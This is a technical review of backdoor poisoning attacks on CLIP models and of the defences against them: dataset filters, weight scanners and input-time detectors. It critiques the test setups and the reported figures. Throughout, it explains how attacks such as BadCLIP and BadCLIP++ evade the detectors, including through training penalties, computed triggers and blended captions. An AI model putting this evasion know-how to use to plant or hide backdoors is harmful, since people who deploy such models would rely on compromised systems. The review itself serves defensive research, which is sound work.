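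| Targeted poisoning of one photo | 100% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

For the patch, removing 1% of the data was enough. Huang and colleagues suggest 5% for triggers in general.

The Nashville attack, which applies a colour filter to the whole photo, sometimes works even when few poisoned pairs survive filtering. DAO detected this attack with an AUC of 99.62%, so a random poisoned pair scored lower than a random clean one only 0.38% of the time. To survive the removal of the highest-scoring 10% of pairs, a poisoned pair must score lower than about a tenth of the clean pairs. At most about 4% of the poison, or roughly 90 of 2,300 pairs, can therefore have survived, but the ASR was still 9.6%. For the attack with several targets, at most about 290 pairs can have survived. Adding an image-only objective when retraining reduced the two attacks' success rates to 0.3% and 0.2%.

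Removing the pairs changed zero-shot accuracy by a point or less. Huang and colleagues explain that many of them were useless, such as placeholder images saying that a photo is no longer available. DAO also ranked a large group of near-identical birthday-cake images highly, though nobody is known to have planted them. The study doesn't include a comparison with removing a random 10% of the data, which would show how much of the data was really useless.

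They also conclude that the cut leaves linear-probe accuracy unaffected, which is true for most of the attacks. But in an attack with three triggers and one target, average accuracy over seven image collections fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on food photos from 54.4% to 47.1%.

According to the abstract, a defender can clean a dataset of this size within 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. That figure covers only the scoring, which takes about one GPU hour. Training the model that supplies the embeddings takes about 100 GPU hours, and retraining on the cleaned data takes nearly as long, so the method roughly doubles the compute needed for training. A much smaller embedding model would take less compute to train, but it might not learn the backdoor, as in Carlini and Terzis's experiments with a model of 1 million parameters.

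### An attacker who knows the detector

Huang and colleagues tested one attack designed to evade their detector. The attacker added the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the training loss, so that training would push them into more crowded regions. Detection got slightly easier, with SLOF's AUC rising from 99.86% to 100%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the neighbours changing with every batch, so an image that blends in with one batch can stand out in the next.

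The result is weak evidence that the detector is robust, because an attacker who controls the training wouldn't normally hand over the poisoned data. An attacker who only poisons the data would have to change the trigger, the captions or the choice of photos, and BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ change all three.

### The attackers' own tests with ABL

In the 2024 BadCLIP study, Liang and colleagues tested ABL by using OpenAI's clean model to pick out 2,000 suspicious pairs. In one version of the test, they then had the model unlearn those pairs. Afterwards, the ASR was 99.93% for BadCLIP, 99.56% for the plain BadNets patch and 99.79% for SSBA, the nearly invisible trigger. SSBA had reached only 50.28% without a defence. The test is therefore weak evidence about BadCLIP's stealth, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy has limited success with models such as CLIP.

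Deleting the 2,000 pairs before fine-tuning worked better, halving SSBA's ASR to 25.42%, but BadCLIP's stayed near 90%. The graph of similarity scores also shows BadCLIP's poisoned pairs mixed in more closely with the clean ones.

BadCLIP was particularly well suited to evading this filter. The filter used OpenAI's model to score how similar each image was to its caption, and the attacker had computed the trigger so that the same model would treat patched photos as similar to bananas. A filter using another encoder might have detected the mismatch more easily. The defender also deleted only 0.4% of the data, compared with 10% in the DAO experiments.

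These studies use the name ABL for different filters. Huang and colleagues flag the pairs with the lowest loss. In the BadCLIP++ study, Liang and colleagues flag the 1% of pairs whose images and captions are least similar, which would usually have a high loss. Their version failed against nearly every attack, with an ASR of 96.56% for BadNets (compared with 97.00% without a defence), 99.68% for BadCLIP and 99.91% for BadCLIP++.

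### BadCLIP++ under DAO

The BadCLIP++ study includes a test of DAO itself, in which the detector caught 68.38% of the poisoned images. Set beside the AUC of 99.86% for the patch, this looks like a large improvement in stealth. But the two studies measured different things under different conditions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | OpenAI's trained model |
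| Poisoning rate | 0.01% to 0.1% in the main tests | 0.3% |
| Images scored | the training images | validation images with triggers added |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 128 |
| k | 16 | 64 |
| Result | AUC, and false alarms at 95% detection | share of poison caught |

The size of the neighbourhood is probably a bigger problem than the poisoning rate, since DAO's AUC for the patch was 100% at both 0.1% and 1% poisoning. With a k of 64 in a batch of 128, the neighbourhood covers half the other images, so it is hardly local. Huang and colleagues kept k at or below 256 in batches of 2,048 for this reason.

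Liang and colleagues also added triggers in five sizes, from 8 to 64 pixels across, to imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size. The model had learned a 16-pixel trigger and may not have responded to all the other sizes, so some of the "missed" images may not have activated the backdoor.

Even with the plain BadNets patch, DAO caught only 78.32% of the poisoned images in this test, compared with 72.82% for BadCLIP and 68.38% for BadCLIP++. BadCLIP++ therefore seems harder to detect than BadNets, but by about 10 percentage points, not the 30 or so that a comparison across the two studies suggests. None of these results can be judged without the share of clean images flagged, because a detector that flagged 68% of all images at random would catch about 68% of the poisoned ones.

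Neither study includes the simple experiment that would settle the matter, in which a defender would train on the BadCLIP++ dataset and score its training images with a k of 16 and batches of 2,048.

### Asking a language model whether the caption fits

The other two filters in the BadCLIP++ study are VDC and PSBD. The table gives the share of poisoned items each filter caught and the share of clean items it wrongly flagged. The WaNet attack slightly warps the whole image.

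| Attack | VDC: poison caught | VDC: clean flagged | PSBD: poison caught | PSBD: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.23% | 28.85% | 94.20% | 49.90% |
| WaNet | 86.71% | 28.53% | 8.70% | 49.70% |
| BadCLIP | 64.35% | 22.85% | 92.80% | 50.20% |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.21% | 29.43% | 0.30% | 50.40% |

VDC looks for captions that don't match their images, without using the suspect model. Liang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can read images, to generate five questions about each image-caption pair and score how well the caption fitted. VDC flags pairs that score below 0.25.

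The blended captions of BadCLIP++ are meant to defeat this kind of check, and the drop from 89.23% for BadNets to 58.21% suggests that they partly worked. BadCLIP evaded the check nearly as well, which is harder to explain because its captions don't describe the photos. CLIP nearly classifies a third of BadCLIP's photos as bananas, so perhaps the language model also accepted some of those captions.

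Small differences in these figures probably mean little. VDC's result for a clean pair can't depend on which attack is present elsewhere in the dataset, but the share of clean pairs it flagged ranged from 20.01% to 29.43% across attacks. Either the samples were small, they differed between attacks, or the language model's answers were unstable.

If the figures for BadCLIP++ applied to the whole dataset, VDC would remove about 873 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs and 147,000 clean ones. About 627 of the remaining 352,000 pairs, or 0.18%, would still be poisoned, which is far above the 0.01% that is enough for a simple patch trigger to work when training from scratch.

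### A detector that points the wrong way

PSBD measures how stable a model's predictions are. The defender runs the trained model repeatedly, randomly switching off parts of it and slightly altering the image's colours, and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Liang and colleagues flag an image if this drop is larger than the median drop for validation images, so the test necessarily flags about half of all clean images.

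The 0.30% in the table suggests that the score largely separates poisoned images from clean ones, although the paper concludes from it that the two are indistinguishable. If the score couldn't tell them apart, it would flag about half of the poisoned images as well. Instead, 99.7% of them fell in the half with the smaller drops, presumably because the trigger fixes the prediction too firmly for small disturbances to change it. A defender who flagged that half would have caught almost all of the BadCLIP++ poison but lost about half the clean data.

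That defender would have missed 94.20% of the BadNets images and 92.80% of the BadCLIP images, because the predictions for both changed easily. An attacker who knows which half of the data the defender removes can choose an attack whose images fall in the other half. A filter that treats very small and very large drops as equally suspicious might work better, but the median threshold doesn't show how extreme the poisoned images' scores were.

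### Looking for dense clusters during training

DAO and the k-distance flag images in unusually empty regions of the embedding space, while *DIFT*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, flags images in unusually crowded ones. *DIFT* studied contrastive learning on images alone, in which a model learns to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings, and did not test CLIP.

The defender checks the embeddings after each pass through the training data and flags the images with the smallest k-distances as suspects. Some clean images also lie in crowded regions, so the defender compares the suspects with ten trusted images from every class. A clean suspect should be close to the trusted images of at least one class, while a poisoned one tends to be far from all of them. The defender keeps only the suspects flagged repeatedly over successive passes, then finds the rest of the poisoned cluster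 with label spreading, which extends a label from known points to similar ones.

The defender then trains the encoder briefly to push the detected images apart and continues normal training without them. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the training method SimCLR, this lowered the ASR from 99.0% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 87.4% to 87.0%. An older defence that filtered out dense clusters and retrained the model left an ASR of 47.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, DIFT lowered the ASR from 49.1% to 5.3% but also lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 45.9%.

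When Zhu and colleagues detected the poison but skipped the step that pushes the images apart, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at 86.4%. The model had already learned the backdoor by the time the defender found the poison, and further training on clean images mostly didn't remove it. "Early" detection is also relative, since the detection run they plot covers passes 100 to 140, while Huang and colleagues trained their CLIP models for only 30 passes in total.

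Zhu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the distance between embeddings. They argue that with enough poison and a strong enough trigger, the embeddings become nearly identical. But the limit they derive doesn't shrink to zero in that case, and it grows with the number of training steps, so the experiments are better evidence for the clusters than the proof is.

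Defenders disagree over whether poison looks sparse or dense, probably in part because they search different amounts of the data. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images and compared each image with the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, that means 500 poisoned images among 50,000, so a poisoned image can easily have only poisoned neighbours. Huang and colleagues searched random batches to save computing time, and at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch rarely contains a second patched photo. If they had searched all 2.3 million pairs, they would have compared each patched photo with 229 others, and its 16 nearest neighbours might all have been patched.

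Sampling doesn't explain everything, because patched photos still looked isolated in CLIP when a batch held 100 of them. The kind of training and the choice of images may matter too, since the attackers in the DIFT experiments put triggers only on images of the target class. A defender using density on CLIP data would therefore benefit from checking both ends of the ranking and repeating the search with more than one batch size.

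## Tests of methods that inspect the finished model

Feng and colleagues designed a scanner called DECREE for defenders who have a model's weights but not its training data. It detected Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in two studies but missed BadCLIP in a 2024 test by BadCLIP's developers.

DECREE examines only the image encoder, which Xiang and colleagues found to contain both of these backdoors.

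### How DECREE searches for a trigger

A backdoored encoder produces similar embeddings for unrelated images that carry the trigger. Feng and colleagues measured this in two small image-only encoders trained on CIFAR-10. In the clean encoder, random photos had an average similarity of 0.22, and pasting a patch on all of them raised it only to 0.29. In the backdoored encoder, the patch raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

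DECREE doesn't know the patch, so it searches for any pattern with the same effect. It starts with a random pattern t and a random mask m, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It applies both to every image x in a batch of clean images:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

The encoder f turns the altered images into embeddings, and DECREE averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. It then adjusts the mask and the pattern step by step, making the covered area as small as it can while keeping that average above 0.99:

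$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

The term ‖m‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the mask's entries. Feng and colleagues print the first formula with m and 1 − m swapped, presumably by mistake, because their version would make the pattern as large as possible if taken literally.

The last step calculates a score by dividing the covered area by the largest possible area. A solid 16-by-16-pixel patch on a 224-by-224 image would score 256/50,176, or about 0.005. DECREE treats an encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1, which corresponds to a solid square about 71 pixels wide. The pattern can also be faint or scattered over the image.

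The search doesn't need many clean images, and they don't have to come from the encoder's own training data. The score was almost the same with 50 images (0.034) as with 1,000 (0.037).

### The original test

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 with backdoors. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones.

| Encoders | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged |
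|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only, CIFAR-10 | an image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| Image-only, ImageNet | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP | an image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP | captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The last row shows Carlini and Terzis's attack. All three misses had the word "one" as the target. Feng and colleagues explain that an attack with many captions, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a good photo of a truck", has several nearby targets instead of a single one, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. A slightly higher threshold would have separated the clean and backdoored encoders in that row.

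The result is strong for this kind of backdoor, but the test favoured the detector. It included only attacks that worked well, with an ASR of at least 99% for image targets or a backdoor z-score above 2.5 for captions. The CLIP encoders also seem to come from a single OpenAI model, which Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. The 24 clean encoders are therefore weak evidence of how often DECREE would flag clean CLIP models with a different training history.

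The usual trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. On CIFAR-10, encoders with a white trigger scored 0.037 on average, while those with green and purple triggers of the same size scored 0.082 and 0.081, not far below the threshold.

Feng and colleagues also tested DECREE on three other attacks against image-only encoders. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch trigger and scored about 0.08. It missed SSLBackdoor and CTRL, which both scored about 0.23. SSLBackdoor had an ASR below 10%, so there was little backdoor behavior to detect. CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image, while DECREE is designed for patches.

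### The cost of evading DECREE

An attacker who controls the training can add a penalty for making triggered images too similar to one another. Feng and colleagues tried this on small CIFAR-10 encoders, ten for each strength of the penalty:

| Strength of the penalty | ASR | Clean accuracy | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 76.22% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.60% | 72.95% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.90% | 72.48% | 0.140 |
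| 2 | 31.00% | 72.08% | 0.276 |

They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high ASR, because the attack has to bring every triggered image close to the same target while pushing those images apart. The trade-off is real, but the table doesn't show how steep it is near the threshold of 0.1, which the score crosses somewhere between strengths of 0.5 and 1. If the score and the ASR both change linearly in that range, the ASR at the threshold would be about 87%, which many attackers would accept. The drop of 3 to 4 points in clean accuracy might be a bigger problem for them.

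### How BadCLIP scored

BadCLIP has no such penalty. Its attacker instead computes a trigger that OpenAI's clean model already embeds near bananas. In 2024, Liang and colleagues ran DECREE on the clean image encoder and five backdoored ones, and reported one score for each. The last column gives the width of a solid square covering the same area.

| Encoder | DECREE score | Equivalent square |
|---|---|---|
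| Clean | 0.167 | 92 pixels |
| BadCLIP | 0.136 | 83 pixels |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 0.054 | 52 pixels |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 | 52 pixels |
| Blended | 0.048 | 49 pixels |
| TrojVQA | 0.017 | 29 pixels |

DECREE detected four of the five attacks, including Carlini and Terzis's and even Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image. It missed BadCLIP, the only attack that scored above 0.1. The pattern DECREE recovered for BadCLIP was scattered over the whole image, as was the clean encoder's, while the patterns for the other attacks were more concentrated.

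The likely reason is that DECREE depends on a change that backdoor training usually makes to the encoder. Training on an arbitrary trigger makes the encoder map all triggered images to one region of its embedding space, and a fairly small pattern is then enough to push any image into that region. Because BadCLIP's patch is computed rather than arbitrary, training has to change the encoder less. If the poisoned encoder is close to the clean one, a search that uses only the encoder will give similar results for both.

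BadCLIP's own trigger is only 16 pixels wide and would score 0.005, so a pattern much smaller than the one DECREE found does activate the backdoor. This patch probably doesn't meet DECREE's condition that triggered photos be 99% similar to one another. A triggered photo can be classified as a banana without being that similar to every other triggered photo, and real banana photos aren't that similar to one another either. Even Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard produced an average similarity of only 0.78 in their own model, so DECREE would have had to find a pattern that made photos more similar than the real trigger did.

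The search may also have missed the patch, since gradient descent doesn't always find the smallest solution. Measuring the average similarity of photos with the real trigger would show which explanation is right. Either way, a low score proves that a small pattern with the required effect exists, but such a pattern may exist even when the score is high.

Liang and colleagues write that BadCLIP can bypass state-of-the-art detection. For scans of the finished model, their evidence is a single score from one detector with a fixed threshold. The clean encoder scored only 0.031 higher than BadCLIP, and testing one clean encoder can't show how much clean encoders' scores normally vary. A defender with several clean encoders of the same type could set a threshold closer to those encoders' scores and might catch BadCLIP.

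### Three detectors in the BadCLIP++ study

Liang and colleagues (2026) set DECREE's threshold from clean models, and it then flagged BadCLIP 30% of the time. They also tested two other detectors, MM-BD and SEER.

MM-BD comes from work on ordinary classifiers. For each label, it searches for an input that makes the model prefer that label to all others by the widest possible margin. A backdoor's target label should have an unusually wide margin. The method needs no clean images, but it needs labels, so Liang and colleagues built a zero-shot classifier from the ImageNet class names.

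SEER searches for the target and the trigger at the same time. It starts with a text embedding that is the average over a dictionary of words. It then adjusts this embedding, an image pattern and a mask together so that images with the pattern become similar to the text. After each round, it keeps the ten words closest to the current text embedding. It flags the model if the final anomaly index is above 3. In principle, the joint search suits CLIP well because the defender doesn't have to specify the target in advance.

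The table gives the share of cases that each detector flagged, for the clean model and some of the 13 attacks:

| Model | DECREE | MM-BD | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| BadNets | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Blended | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| TrojVQA | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| BadEncoder | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| VLTrojan | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| BadCLIP++ | 10% | 30% | 20% |

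All the rates, including those for the other six attacks, are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each cell covers ten models or ten runs of the detector. If it covers ten independent models, 3 detections out of 10 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 7% to 65%, and 1 out of 10 with a rate up to about 45%. The gap between BadNets and BadCLIP++ under DECREE is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ could easily be. If each cell instead covers ten runs on the same model, the rates mostly reflect how much the detector's results depend on its random starting points.

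MM-BD flagged BadCLIP slightly more often than BadNets, so the design that worked against DECREE doesn't seem to help against every detector. BadCLIP++ had the lowest or joint lowest rate in every column, which is reasonable evidence that it is harder to detect than most of the older attacks, but it can still be detected. If the three detectors made their errors independently, a defender who ran all of them would flag BadCLIP++ about 50% of the time, BadCLIP 83% of the time and a clean model 19% of the time. Real detectors probably miss some of the same backdoored models, so the first two figures are likely too high.

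The results for the older attacks suggest that DECREE worked less well in the 2026 study than in 2024. TrojVQA had by far the lowest score in 2024, at 0.017, so almost any threshold should have caught it, but DECREE flagged it only 40% of the time in 2026. BadEncoder also scored well below the threshold in 2024, and DECREE flagged it only 20% of the time in 2026. Liang and colleagues used a new threshold, combined the size of the mask with the gain in similarity, and used batches of 32 images. These changes, or differences between the poisoned models, may explain the drop. They may also partly explain the low rate for BadCLIP++.

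It is also surprising that DECREE misses BadCLIP++, because the attacker deliberately pulls the embeddings of triggered images into a tight cluster, the property DECREE is designed to detect. Either the cluster is still too loose to reach an average similarity of 0.99, or the search often failed to find an existing pattern.

The other two detectors have the opposite problem: they sometimes flagged models whose backdoor barely worked. VLTrojan had an ASR of only 2.69%, but SEER flagged it every time and MM-BD half the time. They may be responding to side effects of the poisoned training, since VLTrojan also lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, more than any other attack. If so, they might also flag a clean model that someone has fine-tuned badly. The clean row is a reliable measure of false alarms only if it includes clean models with the same amount of further training.

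To save time, Liang and colleagues also restricted MM-BD's labels with a limit of 954, the number of the banana class in ImageNet. A real defender wouldn't know to use that number. If the limit works as it usually does in Python, the scan covered classes 0 to 953 and left out banana, which would make the rates in the MM-BD column hard to interpret.

### Scanning the text encoder

DECREE can't find triggers made of words. It adjusts pixels gradually, but one word can't be gradually turned into another, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with their length. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with AMDET, a scanner for text encoders that searches the continuous vectors the encoder first converts words into.

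The method relies on an effect called feature assimilation. A text encoder produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in the input. When the text includes a backdoor's trigger, these vectors become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. In a clean model, most of the attention goes to the marker that opens the text, but in a backdoored model it moves to the trigger, which then dominates the other tokens.

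AMDET inserts an adjustable vector right after the opening marker in thousands of ordinary texts, and changes it to achieve three things:

- the vectors of all the tokens become similar to one another
- the output for the whole text moves away from what it was without the insertion
- the output also differs from that of a trusted model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP, given the same insertion.

A vector that achieves this doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because Wang and colleagues found such vectors even in OpenAI's official text encoder, where nobody is known to have planted one. When they passed one to an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the text described. They compare these natural backdoor features to adversarial examples that work on any input.

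AMDET distinguishes planted backdoors from natural ones by examining how the loss changes around the vector it has found. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor and an irregular surface around a natural one. AMDET flags the model only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive, as they would be in a bowl, and the vector has the expected effect on nearly all test texts.

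Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders from CLIP and two related models. On average, it detected 88.9% of the backdoored encoders, and 91.9% of the encoders it flagged had a backdoor. The average F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 89.9%. Each scan took five to six minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Half of the test models had backdoors, and the share of flags that are correct depends on that proportion. For CLIP with one of the two attacks, AMDET caught 275 of 300 backdoored encoders but also flagged about 40 clean ones, or 13% if there were also 300 clean encoders. At these rates, if only one in a hundred downloadable encoders had a backdoor, about 93% of the flags would be false alarms. With SigLIP, a related model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

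AMDET needs the trusted model. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that uses it, AMDET detected nothing. This requirement is often reasonable, because many people who download a fine-tuned CLIP can also get OpenAI's original, but it means AMDET can't help with a model that a stranger trained from scratch.

AMDET was also tested against an attacker who penalises assimilation during training. At the strongest penalty, the attack still had a success rate of 97.5%, and AMDET still caught 97% of the models. This is encouraging, but the penalty may have been too weak to matter, since it reduced the attack's success so little.

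AMDET doesn't apply to BadCLIP or BadCLIP++, whose triggers are in the images. It might also miss BadTextTower, Xiang and colleagues' text-encoder attack, because it searches for a vector that redirects every text to the target, and BadTextTower's nonsense word only has to redirect queries about cars.

### Prompt-tuned models

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports high detection rates for an attack called BadCLIP, but this is the prompt-learning attack by Bai and colleagues. The paper considers a victim who sends data to a company that adapts CLIP by prompt tuning. The company trains only a small extra network, which produces part of the prompt separately for each image.

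The backdoor is in an extra network whose output affects the text embeddings that CLIP compares with the image's embedding. A faint trigger hardly changes the image's embedding, but it changes the network's output and therefore the text embeddings. DECREE can't find such a backdoor because the encoders stay clean.

CLIP-Inspector therefore tests the complete classifier. For each candidate label c, it searches for a faint perturbation δ of the whole image that makes unrelated photos look like members of that class. It changes no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 255, and maximises the average margin

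$$s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} s_{c'}(x+\delta)$$

where s<sub>c</sub> is the image's similarity to the prompt for label c. After 32 steps, it records how often the perturbation works on other photos and how low the loss was. The target of a backdoor should be easy to reach, with a high success rate and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector combines the two into one score per label and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

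Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten image collections. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly, missing two backdoors and flagging one clean model. Its AUC was 97.3%, compared with 49.5% for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. Both missed backdoors and the false alarm came from collections whose classes the model had trouble telling apart.

With only ten clean models, the false alarm rate is uncertain. The threshold also looks low, because 50 independent, normally distributed scores would include at least one more than two standard deviations above the mean about two-thirds of the time. The scores in clean models were evidently less spread out than that, but this may not hold for every dataset. Jindal and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on known models where possible.

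CLIP-Inspector also correctly identified ordinary CLIP models with Blended-style backdoors in the image encoder, in tests with three trigger patterns. This suggests it could be useful beyond prompt tuning, but the tests didn't include Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP. DECREE missed BadCLIP because it looks for triggered images that are nearly identical. CLIP-Inspector looks for a label that is too easy to reach, so it wouldn't necessarily miss BadCLIP for the same reason.

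The scan also depends on the target label being among its candidates, which it always was in the main tests. Scanning 50 labels took up to an hour on an A100 GPU. At that speed, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet labels could take about 20 hours.

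## Tests of methods that screen inputs during use

A defender who can't rely on scanning the finished model can instead check each image as it arrives. CLIP matches an ordinary photo of a ship to "a photo of a ship" through many features, such as the hull, the mast and the water, but it matches a patched photo to "a photo of a banana" only through the patch. Changing the image or the text should therefore affect the two matches differently.

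### Changing the image

Three older methods, designed for ordinary classifiers, alter the image and check whether the predicted label changes. STRIP mixes the image with many other photos. If the trigger survives the mixing, the label hardly varies, so unusually steady labels are suspicious. SCALE-UP increases the pixel values and checks how often the label stays the same. TeCo damages the image with noise, blur, fog and similar effects, and records how strong each has to be before the label changes. It flags images for which that strength varies a lot between effects, since a trigger may survive blur but not noise.

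Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, tested all three on CLIP alongside their own detector, which changes the text. They published the work in 2025 as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*. For most tests they fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table gives the AUCs with "banana" as the target:

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
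|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 77.2% | 73.7% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| BadNets, model trained from scratch | 6.1% | 65.1% | 77.9% | 92.8% |
| Blended | 11.1% | 69.2% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| SSBA | 35.1% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 92.7% |
| BadCLIP | 79.4% | 66.9% | 44.3% | 69.4% |

STRIP ranked patched images as more suspicious than clean ones in the fine-tuned model but as less suspicious in the model trained from scratch, although both attacks used the same kind of patch. A defender therefore can't tell in advance which end of the ranking to distrust.

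### Changing the text

BDetCLIP needs the embeddings of images and texts, a list of class names and a small set of clean images. For each class, GPT-4 writes several sentences about its appearance, such as the colour, fins and scales of a goldfish. It also writes a short sentence about something unrelated, which the defender adds to "a photo of a goldfish". A clean image should match the descriptions noticeably better than the prompt with the unrelated sentence. This difference should be smaller for a triggered image, because the trigger patch has none of the features described.

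The score adds up this difference over every class y, since the defender doesn't know what the image shows:

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{y}\Big[\cos\big(f(x),\,d_y\big) - \cos\big(f(x),\,r_y\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the image's embedding, d<sub>y</sub> is the average embedding of the descriptions, and r<sub>y</sub> is the embedding of the distracting text. In a made-up example with three classes, a goldfish photo has these similarities before and after someone adds a patch:

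| Class | Clean photo: descriptions | Clean photo: distracting text | Patched photo: descriptions | Patched photo: distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Banana | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The clean photo's differences are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04, so its score is 0.17. The patched photo's differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so its score is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.10, BDetCLIP would flag only the patched photo.

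Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score among the clean images. With 1,000 such images, a new clean image has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower, so false alarms would be rare. But they judge the detector by its AUC, which doesn't show how many triggered images such a strict threshold would miss.

BDetCLIP screened 50,000 images in 3 minutes and 8 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds each. SCALE-UP took 11 milliseconds per image, STRIP 0.3 seconds and TeCo 0.8 seconds.

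The formula explains the speed and perhaps also the weak result on BadCLIP. A cosine is the product of two unit-length embeddings, so the whole sum reduces to a single product:

$$\Omega(x) = \hat f(x)\cdot w$$

The vector w is the sum of the differences between the unit-length versions of d<sub>y</sub> and r<sub>y</sub>. It is the same for every image, so the defender computes it once, and BDetCLIP measures how far each image's embedding points in that direction. BadCLIP's attacker gives triggered photos embeddings close to those of real banana photos, so the two should get similar scores. If so, a threshold that catches the triggered photos would also flag many real banana photos. An attacker who controls the training could also add a penalty that pushes triggered images along w, but Niu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

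The result also depends on the wording of the distracting sentence. When the sentence was allowed to grow from 10 words to 30, the AUC for the Blended attack fell from 88.7% to 64.4% with "ant" as the target.

Fine-tuning the model with CleanCLIP before applying BDetCLIP raised the AUC on BadCLIP from 69.4% to 90.9%, even though the ASR was still 90.2% after fine-tuning. It isn't clear why the AUC rose, and a defender who can only query the model can't fine-tune it.

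### Deep and shallow matches

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, compare an image with different wordings of the caption CLIP chose for it. A real banana photo might have a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a banana" and 0.27 to 0.29 to equivalent phrases. A ship photo with a trigger patch might score 0.32 on that exact caption but only about 0.20 on the others. Song and colleagues call the banana photo's match deep and the ship photo's match shallow.

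In Subspace Detection, the defender embeds many rewordings of the predicted caption and finds a low-dimensional subspace that approximates where the embeddings lie. The defender then searches this subspace for the region that best separates clean images from poisoned ones. The method flags a test image if its embedding lies far from that region.

Song and colleagues report that this method clearly outperforms earlier detectors against leading attacks and works on several image collections. It especially suits attacks that use one fixed caption, because their training data doesn't tie the trigger to other wordings. BadCLIP's matches should hold across more wordings and be harder to catch this way, since its captions vary and its triggered photos lie near photos of real bananas in CLIP's embedding space.

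### Masking the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the suspect encoder and the input image, with no clean data or class names. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and covers the cells one at a time in random order, computing a new embedding at each step. It stops when three-quarters of the cells are covered, because by then even clean images have lost too much detail.

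Covering other parts of a triggered image hardly changes its embedding while the trigger is visible. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding changes sharply because the encoder responds to the rest of the image. A clean image's embedding changes more evenly as parts of the image are covered.

To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings by a factor (50 for CLIP). It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points within that distance of one another. If the average distance is 0.004 for a clean photo and 0.0004 for a triggered one, the radii are 0.2 and 0.02. The clean photo's embeddings change in small steps and stay in one cluster, but a jump of 0.1 splits the triggered photo's embeddings into two. BackdoorIDS flags any image whose embeddings form more than one cluster.

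Huang, Li and colleagues tested it on BadCLIP with two kinds of image encoder, using ImageNet photos, 5% of which carried the trigger. They compared it with PatchProcessing, which removes or shuffles parts of the image and checks for label changes, and with DeDe. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images using the suspect encoder's embeddings. It flags images that the decoder reconstructs poorly, since a triggered image's embedding contains little information about the rest of the photo. The defender needs extra images to train the decoder, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

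| Method | ResNet-50: triggered images caught | ResNet-50: clean images flagged | ViT-B/32: triggered images caught | ViT-B/32: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchProcessing | 63.11% | 31.84% | 82.97% | 26.78% |
| DeDe | 70.20% | 25.26% | 55.12% | 27.97% |
| BackdoorIDS | 93.08% | 28.38% | 95.84% | 25.76% |

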